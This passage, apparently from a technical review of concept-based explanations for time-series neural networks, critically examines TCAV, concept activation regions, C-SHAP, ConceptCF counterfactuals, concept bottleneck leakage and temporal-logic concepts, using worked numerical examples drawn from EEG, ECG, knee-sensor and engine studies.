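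Brenner and colleagues did the reverse, keeping only one frequency band of a real EEG or generating artificial waves within the band. Both versions gave significant scores only for the two slowest bands, delta (1 to 3 Hz) and theta (4 to 7 Hz). When they compared the bands with one another instead of with random recordings, theta remained significant at every layer, but delta was no longer significant, and the three faster bands became significant at some layers. Kim and colleagues had proposed comparing concepts with one another to make fine distinctions. Here, doing so changed which bands were significant, so a TCAV score means little unless one knows what the concept was compared with.

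### Examples selected by rule from health records

A simple rule can pick out patients who share a concept, even from hospital records with thousands of variables. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied a recurrent network that reads a patient's record hour by hour and predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The data covered 47,296 intensive-care patients and 70,770 variables. For the concept "nephrotoxicity" (harm to the kidneys from a drug), the rule selected patients with normal kidney function who then received a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller and later developed kidney injury. The comparison group also developed kidney injury, but without receiving the painkiller. The researchers matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and deaths in hospital.

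A concept in a health record develops over hours or days, so it isn't obvious when to record the activations. Mincu and colleagues tried recording them at the end of the episode, at every hour, and as the difference between start and end. The hourly version generalised best to other times. They also added a measure of whether a concept is appearing in a given patient:

presence at time t = (a_t − a_(t−Δ)) · v / ‖a_t − a_(t−Δ)‖

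where a_t stands for the activations at time t and Δ is a fixed delay, 24 hours for the hospital data. The value is high when the patient's recent change points in the direction of the concept. This separates two questions that are easy to confuse, because a concept can be present without affecting the prediction.

The first test used 10,000 artificial series with two concepts, each of which determined its own label. The presence score rose sharply when a concept appeared, and each label was sensitive only to its own concept. The hospital results were less clear. Kidney injury itself, included as a deliberately circular check, had a clear positive influence, and the painkiller had a small one. Antibiotics, a stand-in for serious infection, also had an influence, but the linear classifiers separated the two groups with only 61% to 65% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Those vectors were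 still highly significant (p < 0.001), so a significant vector can represent its concept poorly.

No vector for the patient's sex was significant. Mincu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the network ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong. They also point out that confirmation bias is possible, because a user can keep adjusting how the vector is built until the expected concept appears. Rules save labelling but make this adjustment easy.

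### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate activations with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar objected in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) that networks learn to separate classes, not concepts. Suppose a network's activations lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the network distinguishes the two groups. The same could happen with an irregular rhythm that occurs in several heart conditions.

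Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. They use a kernel, a function κ that is large when two sets of activations are close together, and define the concept density at a point a as

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, concept examples) − average of κ(a, other examples)

A positive density means that concept examples dominate nearby. With the kernel κ(a, a′) = exp(−‖a − a′‖²), the density is about 0.20 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.20 at the other two, so its sign separates the striped animals from the others. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel finds the boundary of the concept region. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside that region.

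Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested a network that labelled single heartbeats, each with 187 readings, as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four categories of abnormal beat defined by cardiologists, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples each. The kernel classifiers recognised the concepts in new heartbeats more accurately than the linear ones did, especially in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that deeper layers often have fewer units, which makes linear separation harder. The EEG network of Brenner and colleagues fits this explanation, since its last four layers shrink from 19,200 values to 64 and the linear classifiers were least accurate at the end. Decker and colleagues, by contrast, chose the last layer before the output because concepts tend to be easier to separate there.

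Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared both scores with the true share of each class's heartbeats that showed each concept. The correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV. This comparison favours TCAR, which estimates that share, whereas TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score. Regions improve concept detection, but TCAR doesn't measure how much a concept influences the prediction. TCAR would still be high if a network represented a type of beat perfectly but ignored it when making its prediction.

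### The same test on retrained models

*Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of TCAV results by retraining a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heartbeat irregular. The data were 84 ECG recordings, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. The original network had an AUC of 0.976 on new patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

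The researchers used the recordings' annotations of every beat and rhythm to define three concepts: irregular timing between beats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at an early, a middle and a final layer. For each of these nine combinations, they built 200 vectors from up to 300 positive and 300 comparison windows, and compared them with vectors built from randomly labelled windows.

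Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a vector for irregular timing might simply point towards the diagnosis. To control for this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every vector using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one became significant. They then trained four more copies of the network on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training batches, and repeated the controlled analysis on each.

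The table shows how many of the five networks gave a significantly positive (+) or negative (−) association with atrial fibrillation. The remaining networks gave no significant result.

| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 + | 2 +, 2 − | 3 + |
| Abnormal beats | 5 + | 3 +, 2 − | 4 + |
| Distance to rhythm change | 2 +, 3 − | 4 − | 2 +, 2 − |

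In four of the nine combinations, at least two of the retrained networks gave significant results that contradicted the original network's. One of these, the distance to a rhythm change at the final layer, had looked the most convincing after controlling for the diagnosis. Jennah and colleagues report that three combinations replicated, but their rule requires a significant result in the same direction from all five networks. The distance to a rhythm change at the middle layer was not significant in the original network, so only two combinations meet the rule: irregular timing and abnormal beats at the early layer.

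The direction also changed between layers of a single network. In the original, irregular timing counted towards atrial fibrillation at the early layer and against it at the middle layer. Someone who had tested only the middle layer would have concluded that irregular beats made the network less likely to diagnose a disorder defined by irregular beats. A significance test can't detect this problem, because all 200 vectors come from the same trained network and show only that its result is consistent.

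The study covers one network design, one dataset and five training runs, so it shows that reversals happen but not how common they are. It also leaves open whether the retrained networks use the concepts differently or the vectors measure something other than the concepts. If the networks do differ, an explanation of one network could still be correct for that network. That might be enough for a hospital that uses a single fixed model, but the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the model was retrained.

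## Concepts defined by formulas

Some concepts need no labelled examples, because a formula describes them completely. For example, anyone can compute the average level of a signal without collecting recordings in which the level is high. C-SHAP, the method behind the knee-sensor explanation, uses only formulas. Jutte and colleagues defined six concepts that apply to any single-channel series. With fixed settings, the formulas always split a signal into the same six parts. The concepts therefore can't drift between training runs the way the concept vectors for heart models did, although the network's use of them can still change.

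### Taking a signal apart

The six parts fit together as follows:

signal = Trend + Bias + Scale × (Low frequency + Variance × High frequency)

Bias and Scale are single numbers, and the other parts have a value at every time step. The algorithm works through the formula from left to right, extracting each part from whatever the earlier steps left over:

1. Trend: fit a straight line by least squares, multiply its slope by time, and subtract the result.
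2. Bias: take the average of the remainder and subtract it.
3. Scale: take the largest absolute value of the remainder and divide by it, so that everything left lies between −1 and 1.
4. Low frequency: apply a filter that keeps slow movements and any faster ones strong enough to pass a threshold, then subtract what it keeps.
5. Variance: slide a short window along the remainder, compute the standard deviation at each position, smooth the result and divide it by its maximum. The window is 27 points long for the knee data.
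6. High frequency: divide the remainder by Variance and keep whatever is left.

For example, an invented series has readings 14, 8, 10 and 20 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 2, so Trend is 0, 2, 4, 6 and the remainder is 14, 6, 6, 14. Subtracting the Bias of 10 leaves 4, −4, −4, 4. Dividing by the Scale of 4 leaves 1, −1, −1, 1, which the last three steps split further.

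### Removing one concept

To measure how much a concept matters, C-SHAP replaces it with the same part of a training signal and reassembles the series. If the training signal has a Scale of 1, the invented series becomes 11, 11, 13, 17, with the same slope and level as before but swings a quarter of the size. The result depends on the training signal used, so Jutte and colleagues average the network's output over 100 training signals. For the knee data, they drew 25 from each activity.

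The network takes raw signals as input, so the decomposition must be invertible, meaning that the signal can be rebuilt exactly from its parts. When no part has been replaced, the network must receive the original series, or the scores would explain its prediction for a different one. A list containing only the average and the largest deviation from it would not be invertible. For the invented series these values are 13 and 7, but countless other series share them, so there would be no way to tell which one to give the network. The six-part formula is invertible because it defines High frequency as whatever is left over.

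The signal does not have to be rebuilt from its parts if the network is trained on the parts themselves, with one input channel for each. A replaced part then goes straight into its channel. Such a network can also use features that do not determine the signal, such as summary statistics. However, this approach requires training a new network, and the explanation applies to that network rather than to one already in use.

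### Dividing up the prediction

The effect of replacing one concept depends on which others have been replaced. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order in which the concepts could be restored. Suppose an engine model has only two concepts, trend and scale, and gives these outputs:

| Concepts that keep their own values | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Trend only | 40 |
| Scale only | 20 |
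| Both | 60 |

Adding trend first raises the output from 10 to 40, a gain of 30, and adding it after scale raises the output from 20 to 60, a gain of 40. Its Shapley value is the average, 35. Scale adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the output with both concepts and the output with neither. The gains from adding each concept alone sum to 40. The other 10 comes from their combination, and the averaging splits it equally between them.

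For m concepts, the value of concept i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other concepts, |S| is the number of concepts in the set, and f(S) is the average output when only the concepts in S keep their own values. The weight in the first bracket is the share of all orderings in which the concepts in S, and no others, come before i. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives this standard weight. The C-SHAP paper has |S| instead of |S|!, which must be a misprint, because the empty set would then have zero weight and the trend in the example would score 20.

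*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) points out that calculating Shapley values exactly requires an output for all 2ᵐ sets of m features. With six concepts and 100 replacements per set, explaining one knee window takes about 6,400 runs of the network. Using the window's 90 points as separate features would take about 39 billion years at a billion runs a second, even with only one replacement per set.

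### Knees and engines

In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, Jutte and colleagues demonstrated C-SHAP on a single case from the energy sector. In a later revision, they applied it to the knee recordings and to simulated aircraft engines.

The knee data gave 11,517 training windows and 1,967 test windows, each overlapping its neighbours by half. The test windows came from the daily activities of two people whose practice drills were in the training data, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the networks would do on new people. The engine data, called Turbofan, track simulated engines as a fault grows until the engine fails. A network used 100 cycles of pressure readings at the compressor outlet to predict how many cycles the engine had left. Turbofan gave 2,086 training windows but only 70 test windows.

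For each task, Jutte and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on the raw signal, ten on the six formula parts, and ten on four parts from a standard method called the wavelet transform. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each set of ten networks. The engine error is the root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Input to the network | Activity accuracy (%) | Engine error (cycles) |
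|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 75.78 ± 3.57 | 20.87 ± 1.08 |
| Six formula parts | 76.87 ± 1.24 | 21.83 ± 1.38 |
| Four wavelet parts | 73.59 ± 1.45 | 22.45 ± 1.46 |

Training on the formula parts made as little difference for the engines as for the activities. The error was about one cycle higher, which is roughly the spread between training runs.

Bias and Scale had the most influence on the activity networks, and Trend had the most on the engine networks. The engine result is plausible too, since a steady change in pressure is a natural sign of wear. Plausibility was the only check on either result. Neither task had a known right answer, such as a concept planted in artificial signals, so the experiments can't show whether C-SHAP would have found an implausible concept if the networks had relied on one. The rankings average the absolute size of each score, so they show how much each concept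 mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the network's output.

### The same signal in wavelets

A wavelet is a short wave-like pulse. The discrete wavelet transform slides stretched and squeezed copies of it along the signal to separate slow movements from fast ones, while preserving roughly when each occurred. In the C-SHAP experiments, it produced a slow part called the approximation and three faster parts called details. These four parts add up to the signal.

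Wavelets have well-understood mathematics, and engineers use them routinely, but they have no single part for amplitude. For example, a window of walking data might combine a slow swing of size 3 with a quick shake of size 1. If the wearer moved half as vigorously, the formula version would change one number, Scale. The wavelet version would have to halve the slow and quick parts separately, so the influence of "how much the leg moves" would be divided between them.

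Jutte and colleagues saw a similar effect when they explained one activity window with both formula and wavelet concepts. Among the formula concepts, Scale had the highest score, while High frequency and Variance mattered little. They concluded that the size of the swings was important, but not their exact shape. Among the wavelet concepts, the approximation scored highest, and the detail containing the rapid oscillation scored relatively low. The network and the window were the same, so the two explanations differ only because the concepts do. Neither explanation is wrong, but a user who saw only the wavelet scores could easily miss that amplitude mattered most.

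### New formulas for a new machine

The six concepts are less universal than they look. When Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied C-SHAP to a small computer's electrical current, they rewrote the list. The current jumps between levels as the computer works, which a straight trend line describes badly. They used this formula instead:

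signal = Levels + Peaks + Scale × (Low frequency + High frequency)

An algorithm detects sudden jumps, and the levels concept is the average within each stretch between two jumps. Peaks are statistical outliers. A convolutional network used 100 readings to classify a computer as running normally, having a broken fan or having an unstable power supply, and it was right 83.8% of the time.

Levels had the most influence, and its scores dropped where the network made mistakes. The network often confused normal operation with a broken fan in a narrow range of current where both occur. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer window would often contain more than one level and so be less ambiguous. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with windows of 200 readings and 92.3% with 400, and the influence of Levels rose too.

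This is the best evidence that formula concepts are useful, because the explanation led to a specific change that worked. However, longer windows give a network more information anyway, and an ordinary search over window lengths might have found the same improvement. Jutte and Odyurt leave that comparison to future work. Their test data also came from only six image-processing runs.

### Changing concepts until the prediction flips

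A Shapley value measures how much Scale contributed to the label "walk", but not how much smaller the swings would have to be for the network to predict "sit". A counterfactual explanation shows this with a slightly altered input that gets a different prediction. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) credits Wachter and colleagues with popularising the idea in 2017. Most methods for time series alter single points or segments. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) alters concepts instead, using the six formula parts, wavelet parts or frequency bands.

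For one walking window, the method found that the network would have predicted "sit" if Scale had been lower and Bias had shifted. The competing methods also flattened the signal, but a reader would have to compare two curves to see what had changed.

ConceptCF finds its answer with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and random change. The first generation contains 50 copies of the nearest unlike neighbour (the most similar training signal from a different class), 49 of them randomly changed. In each later generation, the algorithm picks ten parents, mixes their concepts to make new candidates and changes each concept with a probability of 20%. It changes a number such as Scale by adding random noise, within the range found in the training data. It replaces a sequence such as Low frequency with a similar one from another training signal,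 because noise on single points would add fast changes to a part that should contain only slow ones. It occasionally resets a concept to its original value to limit the number of changes.

The algorithm ranks candidates by a fitness score:

fitness = −0.4 × (1 − confidence) − 0.6 × distance − 0.4 × share of concepts changed − 0.2 × implausibility − 100 if the prediction has not changed

Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the new class. Implausibility measures how much worse an autoencoder rebuilds the altered signal than the original. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress signals and rebuild them. The search stops after 100 generations, or after 15 without improvement.

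The first generation includes one unaltered copy of the neighbour, and the two best candidates always survive, so the search must end with a changed prediction if the network puts the neighbour in a different class. This guarantee can fail if the network misclassifies the neighbour.

### How ConceptCF compares

Jutte and colleagues tested the method on five datasets: body movements, artificial shapes, coffee samples, heartbeats and the GunPoint hand movements. They compared it with five earlier methods. Wachter's method adjusts individual points, and Native Guide copies segments from the nearest example in a different class. Sub-SpaCE also substitutes segments, but chooses them with a genetic algorithm. TSEvo also uses a genetic algorithm, and can change either stretches of time or frequencies. Glacier alters the signal's compressed form inside an autoencoder.

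All the methods changed the prediction every time, except Wachter's, which did so in 92.9% of cases on the coffee data. The table averages the other results over the five datasets, and the ConceptCF results use the six formula parts. Lower is better for distance and the share changed.

| Method | Confidence | Distance | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptCF | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 of concepts |
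| Wachter | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.00 of points |
| Native Guide | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.36 of segments |
| TSEvo | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.35 of points |
| Glacier | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 of points |
| Sub-SpaCE | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 of segments |

Wachter's method changed the original signal less than ConceptCF did on four of the five datasets. Glacier produced the most plausible signals, and ConceptCF and Native Guide tied for second.

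Jutte and colleagues emphasise the last column, where ConceptCF looks best, but that column gives the share of concepts changed for ConceptCF and the share of points changed for the other methods. Changing one concept out of six gives ConceptCF a score of 0.17, even if changing that concept, such as Scale, alters almost every point in the signal. Measured in points, ConceptCF would probably score close to 1, like Wachter's method and Glacier. Jutte and colleagues also claim that ConceptCF has the lowest share changed on every dataset, but TSEvo's share is slightly lower in their own results for coffee (0.237 against 0.262) and GunPoint (0.312 against 0.330). Another table in the paper gives ConceptCF's coffee figure as 0.179.

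The coffee result deserves little weight anyway. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists the dataset as having 28 test samples and classifies it as spectra rather than sensor readings, so a "trend" in this data is a change along the spectrum, not over time.

The three ways of building concepts performed about equally well, except that the wavelet version had to change more of its parts. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on which parts a user can understand. Even among the formula parts, some changes are easier to understand than others. "Lower the Scale" is a clear instruction, but if the algorithm replaces Low frequency with a sequence from another signal, the user has to compare two curves again.

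The same competitors did less well in tests of a related method from August 2026. *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) splits a signal into oscillations from fastest to slowest, then swaps them one at a time for those of the nearest unlike neighbour until the prediction changes. This worked for all 50 signals tested from each of two datasets, machine vibrations and the wingbeats of fruit flies. Wachter's method succeeded on 58% of the vibrations and 30% of the wingbeats, and Glacier on 100% and 36%. Both research teams took these two competitors from the same software library, so much of the difference between the teams' results must come from the data and settings. For example, Jutte and colleagues had turned off early stopping.

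An advantage of a fixed formula, such as the one for scale, is that it is the same calculation for every signal. IMFACT derives its oscillations and their speeds from each signal separately, so the third oscillation in one signal may correspond to a different physical process from the third in another, as Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge. IMFACT also never replaces the slow remainder of the signal, so it cannot detect whether a different trend would have changed the prediction.

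### Choices made by hand

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm applies the formulas. If it removed Bias before Trend from the invented series 14, 8, 10, 20, it would find a Bias of 13 instead of 10 and a Scale of 7 instead of 4. The parts would still rebuild the series perfectly, so invertibility doesn't show which order is right. The name "Bias" can also mislead. The series has an average of 13, but the standard order gives a Bias of 10, which is where the trend line starts if time is counted from zero.

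Jutte and colleagues call their order pragmatic, and they chose the other settings by looking at the results. One of these settings is the threshold σ√(2 ln n), which separates Low frequency from High frequency, where n is the number of points. In the rule they borrowed, σ is the noise level, but they set it to 1. The threshold for a 90-point window is then 3.0, even though the signal has been rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Few fast movements can exceed it, so most probably end up in High frequency however regular they are. The researchers say the effect of such settings on the explanations still needs testing.

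### Signals that could not exist

C-SHAP takes its replacements from real signals, but the combinations may not be realistic. For example, replacing the Scale of a window recorded lying down with that of a walking window produces a signal that combines a lying posture with movements as large as those of walking. The training data contained no such signal, but the network's response to it still counts towards the scores of both Bias and Scale.

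A known weakness of Shapley values is that they can depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested a model that detects outliers in artificial data, where the correct explanation was known. Splicing features from different samples created new outliers, and the resulting scores often ranked the wrong features highest. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who manipulated a model's explanation by altering its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which left its predictions on real data unchanged.

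Some recent forecasting models can avoid this problem for ordinary inputs. As *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* explains, they accept histories of any length and any set of extra variables, so one can leave out a group of inputs instead of replacing it. This doesn't help with most concepts. Amplitude, for example, can't be left out because every signal has one.

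ConceptCF is less exposed to this problem because its fitness score penalises implausible signals and the user sees the final result. But that penalty has the smallest weight of the four objectives, and it depends on what the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct.

### Patterns missing from the list

A pattern without a formula, such as the irregular timing of heartbeats in atrial fibrillation, cannot get its own score. The six-part formula would divide that irregularity among Low frequency, Variance and High frequency, and a cardiologist would learn only that "rapid changes" mattered. The scores would still add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average output with every concept replaced, so the user would have no sign that an important pattern was missing.

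Adding a formula for beat timing would help, but someone would first have to suspect that timing mattered. The new part would also have to fit into an invertible decomposition, unless the network was trained on the parts. Jutte and colleagues chose their formulas to be meaningful to people, but neither the C-SHAP paper nor the ConceptCF paper tested whether users understood the explanations.

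## Models trained to predict through readable concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model predict from concepts, whereas TCAV and C-SHAP examine how an already trained network responds to them. For time series, the hard part is choosing the concepts. People can pick them, a program can draw them from a formal language, or a large language model can propose them. In each case the concepts have readable definitions before training, but what the trained model computes for a concept may not match its definition.

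### How a bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns the input x into concept values c = g(x), usually between 0 and 1, and the second turns those values into a prediction y = f(c). Suppose a bottleneck for the knee recordings has two concepts, "thigh upright" and "wide swings", with these correct values:

| Activity | Thigh upright | Wide swings |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 1 |
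| Stand | 1 | 0 |
| Sit | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | 0 |

Standard training needs these values for every window as well as the activity, although some bottlenecks, such as ConceptTime's, do without concept labels. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = prediction error + λ · total concept error

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary network, and the names of its two middle values are meaningless. As λ grows, these values move closer to their labels, but the prediction may become less accurate.

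A user can also correct a concept value, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose the model gives a window the values 0.9 and 0.3 and predicts "stand". A physiotherapist who knows that the wearer was walking slowly can raise "wide swings" from 0.3 to 1. The second part of the model then recomputes the prediction from 0.9 and 1, and the prediction changes to "walk" without retraining. Editing an attribution score doesn't change the prediction, because the model never uses the score.

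### Concept leakage

The two concepts cannot separate sitting from lying, because both activities score 0 on each. A jointly trained model can still tell them apart by giving them slightly different values of "wide swings", such as 0.02 for sitting and 0.10 for lying. The second part of the model can use this difference, while the concept still looks correct because both values round to 0.

Minimizing the loss encourages this. If both errors are cross-entropies, a common choice for labels, guessing between two equally likely activities adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss per window. Separating them removes nearly all of that. The concept error rises by 0.02 for sitting and 0.11 for lying, or about 0.06 on average, so the trick lowers the total loss unless λ is above 11. Even then, the model could use concept values of 0.01 and 0.02 instead, which would add less concept error.

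This is concept leakage, also called information leakage. It makes the explanation misleading, because a user would see "lie" explained by a slight increase in swinging. It also makes interventions backfire. If the user corrects the 0.10 to its true value of 0, the prediction changes from the correct "lie" to "sit".

In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) note that leakage can occur when both parts of a model are trained jointly and concept values can fall between 0 and 1. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop the trick above, but the model could no longer distinguish sitting from lying. Another remedy, which they credit to Havasi and colleagues (2022), is a side channel, an extra path for information that the concepts lack. This makes the concepts less likely to carry that information, but the prediction no longer depends on readable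 concepts alone.

### Two concepts chosen by people

Van Sprang and colleagues built their bottleneck into the Autoformer, a forecasting model from 2021. It is a transformer, a type of network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another. The researchers chose two concepts that need no hand labelling. One is the hour of the day, which comes with the data. The other is the forecast of an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, with weights that anyone can inspect. For example, it might add 0.7 times the last reading to 0.3 times the reading a day earlier.

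The bottleneck is a layer of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the history. The researchers divided the layer's activations into three components. They trained the first to resemble the autoregressive forecast and the second to resemble the hour of the day, and left the third free as a side channel. They tried this in two places, the layer's attention heads and its feed-forward block. Transformers normally carry a copy of each block's input past the block, so the researchers removed that connection at the bottleneck.

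A component holds many numbers and the hour of the day is only one, so the two cannot be compared directly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares how each of them groups the inputs. It first measures the similarity of every pair of inputs i and j, once using the component (K_ij) and once using the concept (L_ij). After centering both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, it computes

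CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. For example, take three inputs with concept values −1, 0 and 1, and measure similarity by multiplying the values. A component with activations 2, 0 and −2 scores 1, even though it is twice as large and runs the other way, while one with activations 1, −2 and 1 scores 0.

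The training loss combines this score with the mean squared error (MSE) of the forecast:

loss = (1 − α) · MSE + α · (1 − average CKA)

The main experiments set α to 0.3 and covered six datasets: electricity use, road traffic, weather, cases of flu-like illness, exchange rates, and the condition of electrical transformers. The models predicted the next 96 time steps, or 24 for illness. The table gives the forecasting errors of the stricter version, which has no free component. The neural network results are averages over five training runs.

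| Data | No bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.497 |
| Road traffic | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.585 | 3.721 | 3.966 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.082 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.165 | 0.174 | 0.178 | 0.034 |

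The feed-forward bottleneck raised the error by 1% to 5%, and the attention bottleneck by 3% to 37%. Adding the free component usually made little difference. The paper reports a much lower traffic error of 0.393 for the feed-forward version with the free component, but this is probably a copying mistake, since the neighbouring column has the same figure and spread.

The bottleneck reduces forecast accuracy only slightly, partly because it constrains the model weakly. Each component is a large block of activations that only has to resemble its concept. The Autoformer's decoder, the half that produces the forecast, also receives part of the recent history directly.

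In the last column, the autoregressive model has a lower squared error than any of the transformers on five of the six datasets. This weakens the case for the whole approach, because someone who wanted a readable forecast could apparently use the autoregressive model alone. Van Sprang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the data contain many linear relationships. But on the weather data, the autoregressive model's error was about 43 times lower than the transformer's, which makes it doubtful that the two models faced equally hard versions of the task.

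### Whether the components match their names

Training a component to resemble a concept doesn't ensure that it will. These are the CKA scores in the feed-forward version with a free component:

| Data | First component and autoregressive forecast | Second component and hour of day |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Electricity use | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Weather | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Illness | 0.01 | 0.00 |

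The illness figures are weekly, so they have no meaningful hour of day. The autoregressive concept does apply to them, but the component named after it has almost nothing in common with it. For electricity, raising α to 0.5 increased the two scores to 0.83 and 0.99 without making the forecasts worse. Leakage is possible even at a score of 0.99, because a component can follow the hour almost exactly and still carry small variations that later layers amplify.

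A concept can also show up in components that weren't trained to match it. In the attention version for electricity, the free component had a CKA score of 0.52 with the autoregressive forecast, nearly as high as the 0.58 of the component trained to match it. The free component also scored 0.67 with the hour of day. In the feed-forward version, these scores were only 0.25 and 0.29.

This probably affected the intervention test. Van Sprang and colleagues shifted the timestamps of the electricity data by 1 to 23 hours, as if a clock were wrong, which made the forecasts worse. They then replaced only the hour-of-day component's activations with those from the correct timestamps. In the feed-forward version, this reduced the error for every shift, bringing it close to its original level. In the attention version, it made the forecasts worse for small shifts. The researchers suggest that attention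 heads represent time in a more complex way. A simpler possibility is that the free component still encoded the wrong hour, so it conflicted with the repaired component.

The successful test shows that the feed-forward network represented the hour in a fairly specific place. The test has less practical value, because anyone who knows the correct time could fix the timestamps before running the model.

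### Concepts written in temporal logic

The hour of the day says nothing about the shape of a signal. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for describing how a signal behaves over time, and engineers use it to specify and monitor machines. Its basic statements are inequalities such as x ≥ 25. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time:

- F_[a,b] ("eventually") requires a statement to be true at some point between a and b steps from now.
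- G_[a,b] ("globally") requires it to be true throughout that interval.
- U_[a,b] ("until") requires one statement to stay true until another becomes true within the interval.

For example, "the temperature reaches 25 degrees within two minutes and stays at or above 22 for the two minutes after that" becomes

F_[0,2] (x ≥ 25 and G_[0,2] (x ≥ 22))

A formula is either true or false of a signal, but it also has a robustness value, which measures by how much. The robustness of x ≥ 25 is x − 25. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "globally" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Suppose the temperatures at minutes 0 to 4 are 20, 24, 27, 25 and 23. The formula allows the temperature to reach 25 at minute 0, 1 or 2:

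| Minute | Margin above 25 | Smallest margin above 22 over this and the next two minutes | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The largest value in the last column is 1, so the formula is true with a margin of one degree. If the last reading were 21 instead of 23, the robustness would be −1 and the formula would be false.

In *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (August 2025), Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues proposed a classifier whose concepts are STL formulas. The abstract of this short paper mentions early results with competitive performance, but the body contains only plans for experiments. The same team published results that November in *Guided by Stars*, where the model is called STELLE.

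A program generates the formulas at random, limiting each to five symbols and three channels so that people can still read it. The program computes each formula's robustness on a fixed set of signals, and the resulting list of numbers is the formula's signature. The signatures (2, −1, 3) and (4, −2, 6), for example, differ only in scale, so one of the two formulas is redundant. The program keeps a new formula only if its signature differs enough from those of the formulas already kept, and it favors the simpler of two similar formulas.

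The team generates the set once and reuses it by rescaling the time intervals, so [30, 40] in a 100-step window becomes [15, 20] in a 50-step window. People therefore choose the language and the limits on length, but they don't choose concepts for their relevance to hearts or engines.

### What STELLE's concept values measure

A robustness value would make a natural concept value, since it has an exact meaning. STELLE uses something less direct. It compares the input with many artificial signals and calculates

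concept value = average of (weight of the artificial signal × robustness of the formula on that signal)

The weight is meant to reflect how closely the artificial signal resembles the input. In the August paper, the weight is 2·exp(−d/ε) − 1, where d is the squared distance between the two signals and ε sets how quickly the weight falls. In the November paper, it is d/ε, which grows as the signals become less alike.

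The two definitions can give concept values with opposite signs. Suppose ε is 1 and there are two artificial signals. The first is identical to the input and satisfies the formula with a robustness of 1. The second is at a squared distance of 4 from the input and violates the formula with a robustness of −1. The August definition gives a concept value of 0.98, which is correctly positive because the input satisfies the formula. The November definition gives −2. This may be a misprint, and later layers could learn to reverse the sign. But if the researchers used the formula as printed, a high concept value would suggest that the input violates the formula.

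STELLE then multiplies each concept value by a score for how unusual the input's robustness would be in other classes:

|robustness − average in the other class| / standard deviation in the other class

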